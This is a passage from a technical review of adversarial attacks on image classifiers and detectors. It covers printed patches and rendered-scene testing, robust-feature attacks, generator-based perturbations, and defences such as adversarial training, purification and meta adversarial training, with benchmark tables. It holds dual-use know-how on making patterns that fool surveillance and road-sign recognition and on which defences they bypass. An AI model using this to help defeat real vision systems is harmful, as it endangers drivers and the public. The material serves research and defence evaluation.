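The pedestrian test is hard to interpret, even with its chart. If the true success rate were 80%, 20 trials could easily give anything from 60% to 95%, so modest differences between angles or distances could be due to chance. Surveillance cameras are also usually more than 1.5 metres away. Zhu and colleagues claim consistently high success rates after printing, but example photographs can show only that the patch sometimes works.

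### Testing one patch from many viewpoints

Photographing every patch from hundreds of positions takes a lot of work. Yuan and Zhang's method, AdvScene, reduces this work by reconstructing a real scene from ordinary photographs. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, partly transparent blobs of colour that a computer can render from new viewpoints. The method inserts an existing patch into the reconstruction, keeps it attached to the object's surface, renders the scene, and records where the attack succeeds.

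To check the renderings, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They compared each photograph of a patched object with a rendering from the same camera position and with a flat overlay, which warps the patch and pastes it onto a rendered picture. The classifier was the vision transformer they had used as the surrogate.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
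|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
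| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overlay is badly wrong at close range and steep angles, where it predicts 59.9% success but the printed patch almost never works. AdvScene's overall success rate is within 1 point of the rate in the photographs, which Yuan and Zhang describe as 99.3% consistency, but its average error across the eight rows is 6.3 points, compared with 19.0 for the overlay. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimates success by 15 to 17 points and is less accurate than the overlay. Even if the rates were equal, the predicted and real attacks could succeed in different views.

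AdvScene could show a generator's patch and a directly optimized patch from exactly the same viewpoints, which is nearly impossible with a hand-held camera. At short distances, its errors are small enough to reveal a large difference between the two patches. For attacks that hide an object or cause any wrong label, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur without a patch. This accounts for difficult views but not for the patch covering part of the object. Rendering a plain patch as well would make it possible to account for both.

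They also compared ways of optimising a patch in rendered scenes. Without EOT, patches almost never worked away from the original viewpoint. Simulating rotation, scale and perspective gave most of the improvement, while simulating only blur or only camera effects gave almost none. A generator trained with EOT would therefore easily beat a direct attack without it, even if the generator contributed nothing.

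The printability term made little difference in these tests, but this is weak evidence against it because the patches went straight from the file into a rendered scene without being printed. AdvScene also can't show whether generators produce colours that print better.

### Robust features as another explanation

If a generated pattern survives printing well, the reason may be the features it contains rather than the generator. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, argue for robust features, which remain useful for classification under noise and are recognised by different models. When they added noise to a picture of a black swan, the classifier's attention moved from the texture of the feathers to the neck, head and beak. Photographs from several distances and angles produced similar attention maps.

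Their attack, RFCoA, starts from a picture of the target class and encodes it with a pretrained autoencoder. It then looks for a code $z$ whose decoded picture several classifiers $f_1,\dots,f_N$ assign to the target class $y^*$ despite added noise $\delta$:

$$z_t=\arg\min_z\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J\big(f_i(\mathrm{Dec}(z)+\delta),\,y^*\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the noise, not the attack's change to the image. The noise makes fragile details useless, and the average over classifiers discourages features that only one of them recognises. The attack then mixes the resulting features into the code $z_x$ of the image $x$ that it wants to alter:

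$$x^{adv}=m\odot\mathrm{Dec}\big(\alpha\odot z_t+(1-S)\odot z_x\big)+(1-m)\odot x$$

The map $S$ is the sigmoid of the absolute value of the gradient, so it is largest where the classifiers' loss is most sensitive to the original code, and it never falls below 0.5. The attack therefore at least halves every original feature inside the decoder, including features that the classifiers hardly use. The algorithm adjusts the weights $\alpha$ and the mask $m$ to reach the target class while changing as little of the picture as possible.

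The RFCoA paper reports better transfer, robustness and stealth than earlier physical attacks. But it does not show that robust features work without a generative model, because RFCoA's pretrained decoder turns codes into pictures much as the GAN does in latent search. RFCoA has no discriminator, but its decoder may still tend to produce smooth, recognisable shapes.

RFCoA's digital results also raise doubts about how widely models share these features. In the February 2026 benchmark, it averaged 24.8% and transferred little beyond a few convolutional networks. The benchmark's perturbation budget of 16/255 may partly explain this, since RFCoA's objective penalises visible change but doesn't cap the change to each pixel. A pattern that transfers poorly could still fool the model it was built for when photographed.

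Comparing four printed patterns would separate the two explanations. Two would be made by optimising pixels directly and two by optimising a generator's latent code. One of each pair would use an ordinary attack loss and the other a loss that rewards robust features. If the feature loss improved both methods equally after printing and the generator gave no further improvement, robust features would be the better explanation.

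### Tests that photographed both kinds of pattern

None of the five 2026 studies photographed both a generator's pattern and a directly optimised one. Three earlier groups printed both kinds on paper and tested them, and all three reported better results for the generator.

Kong and colleagues' driving test of PhysGAN comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it included the original sign. After subtracting the car's drift with that sign, the remaining drift is 1.03 metres for PhysGAN and 0.62 metres for the sticker method. However, PhysGAN had a whole video to train on, while the sticker method had only a single scene.

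Generators also did better in tests of printed adversarial examples by Xiao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. However, Xiao and colleagues tested only one wearer, and Li and colleagues may have allowed the GAN larger changes than the methods they compared it with.

These three tests make it plausible that generators have an advantage on physical objects, but the generators' designers ran all of them, and each was small or poorly matched. The 2026 studies show that directly optimised patterns sometimes still work after being printed, so a generator isn't necessary. They don't show whether a generated pattern would have done better or worse in the same photographs.

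Comparing rates across papers would be misleading because the detectors, cameras and scenes all differ. Yan and colleagues already had both kinds of patch for their digital comparison. Printing the GAN-made patch and a plain square alongside their own would have allowed a much better comparison.

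## What defences do to generated attacks

Most of the victim models in the comparisons so far had no defence. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also includes five defended models, covering three kinds of defence, so its results show whether generated perturbations still work against them.

Adversarial training makes adversarial examples against the network's current weights and trains the network on them:

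$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, usually PGD. With five attack steps, each weight update needs six gradient computations instead of one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) replaced PGD with one FGSM step from a random starting point. In 12 hours they trained an ImageNet classifier that labelled 43% of images correctly under PGD with a budget of 2/255.

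Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network picks the top class with probability $p$, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, this radius is 0.64. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by 16/255 gives a norm of 24.3, so this guarantee does not cover the benchmark's attacks.

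The remaining three defences clean the image before classifying it. HGD trains a denoising network so that the classifier's high-level features for the cleaned image match those for the unperturbed original. NRP trains a purifying network without labels. DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, which ideally removes the perturbation too.

### Ordinary errors in the defended models

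The table gives untargeted success rates on the five defended models.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP (generator) | 41.1% | 29.4% | 97.3% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 41.2% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

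LTP's 41.1% success rate on the adversarially trained model probably overstates the attack's effect. I-FGSM, which hardly transfers to any model, reaches 39.7%, a difference of only 14 images out of 1,000. On an undefended Inception v3, by contrast, LTP succeeds 98.8% of the time and I-FGSM 17.7%. The two attacks most likely score so similarly on the adversarially trained model because it gets nearly 40% of the images wrong without any attack. The benchmark's tables don't report results for unaltered images, so this error rate can't be checked directly.

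A rough correction for ordinary errors is to assume they occur at I-FGSM's rate $b$. An attack with rate $r$ then changes about $(r-b)/(1-b)$ of the answers that would otherwise have been right.

| Attack | Adversarial training, corrected | Randomised smoothing, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| LTP | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| MEF | 13.1% | 20.3% |
| OPS | 35.2% | 58.5% |

These figures are slightly too low if I-FGSM causes some errors of its own. Both defences still stop LTP almost completely, although it has a high success rate on undefended models. Wang and colleagues cite *Fast is better than free* for their adversarially trained model but do not specify which of that paper's networks they used. If it was the ImageNet classifier trained with a budget of 2/255, the model withstood LTP at eight times that budget.

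OPS does much better, perhaps because it averages gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the image, similar to how a smoothed classifier averages its predictions over noisy copies.

Targeted attacks give a cleaner measure, since a classifier's ordinary mistakes rarely produce the attacker's chosen class. M3D, the best targeted generator in the benchmark, reaches its target on 0.2% of images against adversarial training, 0.4% against randomised smoothing, 1.7% against DiffPure and 3.5% against NRP, but 80.2% against HGD.

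### Why HGD stops momentum but not LTP

HGD seems to block MI-FGSM, which succeeds 17.9% of the time, but to have almost no effect on LTP. Most of this difference disappears when the same attacks are compared on an undefended network.

| Attack | Type | Inception v3, undefended | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Per-image | 37.4% | 17.9% |
| MEF | Per-image | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| OPS | Per-image | 98.7% | 98.1% |
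| LTP | Generator | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| CDTP | Generator | 95.9% | 94.8% |
| ADA | Generator | 75.9% | 1.4% |

MI-FGSM was already weak without HGD, and the newer gradient attacks get past the HGD denoiser about as often as LTP and CDTP do. The denoiser may remove part of every perturbation, which would undo only the attacks that had barely fooled the model.

ADA is an exception to this pattern. It trains a generator to disturb the surrogate's attention maps as well as its prediction, but the HGD denoiser removes almost all of the attack's effect. Denoising can therefore work against some generated perturbations.

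Such differences may also arise because a defence can overfit the attacks used to build it, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* after testing 23 attacks against nine defences on 5,000 images. If HGD's denoiser learned to remove fine noise, it could leave LTP's textures in place. Retraining the denoiser on LTP's output would test this explanation. If it is right, the 97.3% should fall sharply.

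Their main example is DiffPure, which transfer attacks largely bypassed despite its designers' claim of state-of-the-art robustness to white-box attacks. The benchmark partly supports this. OPS defeats DiffPure 88.9% of the time, but LTP does so only 26.0% of the time. GE-AdvGAN and DSVA, which are weaker than LTP on undefended models, reach 45.3% and 46.9%. Against NRP, DSVA succeeds only 15.3% of the time. Testing one generator against one cleaning method can therefore make either look good.

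### Generators as a source of training data

A defender can also use a generator to supply the examples for adversarial training, which saves running PGD on every image.

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training*, describe an earlier defence of this kind, which trained the classifier on universal perturbations from a learned generative model. They warn that if the perturbations are fixed or change slowly, the classifier can overfit to them and remain vulnerable to others. Generators that add nearly the same pattern to every image, as Baluja and Fischer's did, would make this more likely.

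Wong and colleagues showed that a network can badly overfit a narrow attack. They trained one CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples that always started from the unaltered image. It labelled 85.2% of clean images correctly but none under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Starting each FGSM step from a random point raised accuracy under PGD to 44.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

Retraining the generator after every classifier update would keep its perturbations effective. But this turns training into a game between two networks, with the same instability that affects GANs.

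### Meta adversarial training against patches

Universal patches are especially expensive to train against. The defender wants weights that minimise the loss under the worst patch:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\;J\big(f_\theta(F(x,\xi,r)),\,y\big)$$

Here $F$ places the patch $\xi$ on the image $x$ at a random position $r$. One patch has to work on many images and in many positions, so finding a strong one takes a long search. The best patch also changes whenever the model's weights change. Metzen and colleagues tested with attacks that ran for 2,500 steps. Running such an attack before every weight update would take about 2,501 gradient computations, compared with six for five-step adversarial training.

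Their method, meta adversarial training (MAT), avoids starting from scratch by storing 1,000 patches and improving them as the network trains. For each image, the algorithm draws five stored patches at random, tries each one and keeps the one that causes the highest loss. It refines that patch with five I-FGSM steps and trains the network on the result. It then moves the stored patch $\Xi$ part of the way towards the refined patch $\xi$:

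$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi$$

With $\sigma=0.25$, a stored colour value of 0.40 and a refined value of 0.60 give a new stored value of 0.45. This update uses REPTILE, a meta-learning algorithm that needs no second derivatives. The stored patches become good starting points, from which five steps are enough for a strong attack. Each update still takes six gradient computations. Choosing the patch adds five forward passes, which take less computation.

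The algorithm keeps the patches varied by giving each one a fixed target class and its own step size, and by starting it from a shrunken training image. *Meta Adversarial Training Against Universal Patches* presents the same method.

The main test used small photographs from 200 classes, with a patch covering about 14% of each photograph. Universal adversarial training (UAT), an earlier method, updates a single patch one step at a time. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest of four kinds of attack.

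| Training | No patch | Patches started from noise | Patches started from photographs | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Adversarial training on patches | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| UAT | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| MAT, stored patches started from noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 23% |
| MAT | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

In tests by Metzen and colleagues, universal adversarial training (UAT) defended well against patches that started from noise, a common default, but less well against some patches that started differently. Meta adversarial training (MAT) did not reduce accuracy on clean images, and even against the strongest patch, its accuracy stayed within 2 points of an ordinary network's accuracy with no patch.

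They also trained YOLOv3 to find traffic lights. A patch covering 0.45% of the image cut the standard detector's mean average precision from 0.41 to 0.09. The best version of MAT kept mean average precision at 0.38 or higher. The false detections that remained often resembled traffic lights, though not closely enough to fool a person.

All of these attacks optimised pixels directly, and such searches can miss strong patches. When the stored patches had started from noise, an ordinary pixel search from noise left MAT's accuracy at 56%, while a search limited to smooth patterns reduced it to 26%. A search through a generator's latent space could also find patches that an ordinary pixel search misses, so a thorough test of a patch defence should include one.

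Certified defences avoid this problem because their guarantees do not depend on a search. Metzen and colleagues describe one from 2020 based on interval bounds. It calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could take for any patch in a given position. If, for example, the true class must score at least 4 and every other class at most 3, no patch there can change the answer. Larger patches widen the intervals until they overlap. The method worked only for tiny patches and considerably reduced accuracy on clean images.

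### From digital patches to printed ones

Metzen and colleagues did not print any patches. They argue that a system that withstands a digital attack should also withstand the corresponding physical one, because a digital attacker controls every pixel of the patch, while a physical attacker must cope with changes in scale, rotation, position and light.

This follows only if the digital attacker could have produced every photograph that the physical attacker can. That is nearly true for patches, because a printer and camera only change a patch's colours, and the digital search allowed any colours. The argument fails for faint perturbations with a small budget, because printing and scanning errors alone can exceed the budget and push the photographed perturbation outside the range a network was trained on.

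Even for patches, the argument applies only to the sizes and positions in the digital test. The traffic-light patches never overlapped a light, but a real sticker could be larger or placed on a light. The channel changes the rest of the scene too, which can cause errors even without a patch. The argument also assumes that the digital test found the strongest patches, and the result with smooth patterns makes that doubtful.

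The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its argument. It predicts that physical attacks will become considerably more difficult against networks trained with MAT. This prediction is reasonable and could be tested with photographs of printed patches.

### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training protects a network but can also make it a better surrogate for attacking other networks. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. The researchers used MIG, a per-image gradient attack, to make adversarial examples on four architectures trained both ways. They tested these examples on eight larger architectures, also trained both ways, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16. The table shows the target networks' average accuracy, so lower values mean better transfer.

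| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made with a robust surrogate transfer slightly better to ordinary victims and much better to robust ones. This holds across architectures, and attacks transferred from one robust convolutional network to another cut the victim's accuracy to 9.02%. One plausible reason is that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features. But all the robust networks were trained with the same method, which may explain some of their shared weakness.

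The finding extends the 2023 review by Zhao and colleagues, which listed adversarially trained surrogates as a way to improve transfer, assuming that smoother networks give more transferable gradients. In the February 2026 benchmark, DRA, which fine-tunes its surrogate, roughly matched LTP on undefended models but had the highest untargeted success rates of any attack on the adversarially trained model (70.8%) and on randomised smoothing (85.7%). LTP may therefore fail against these two defences as much because of its surrogate as because it uses a generator. Training LTP against a robust network would help to separate these two causes.

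Part of the risk of publishing a robust model's weights falls on other people's robust models, but withholding one set of weights does little to protect them. Wong and colleagues released their pretrained networks in 2020, and their training method takes 12 hours on ImageNet. *Defense That Attacks* also promises to release 36 adversarially trained networks used in its experiments. A developer gains more by testing a defence with attacks made on robust surrogates, because testing only with attacks made on ordinary surrogates can greatly overstate the defence's strength.
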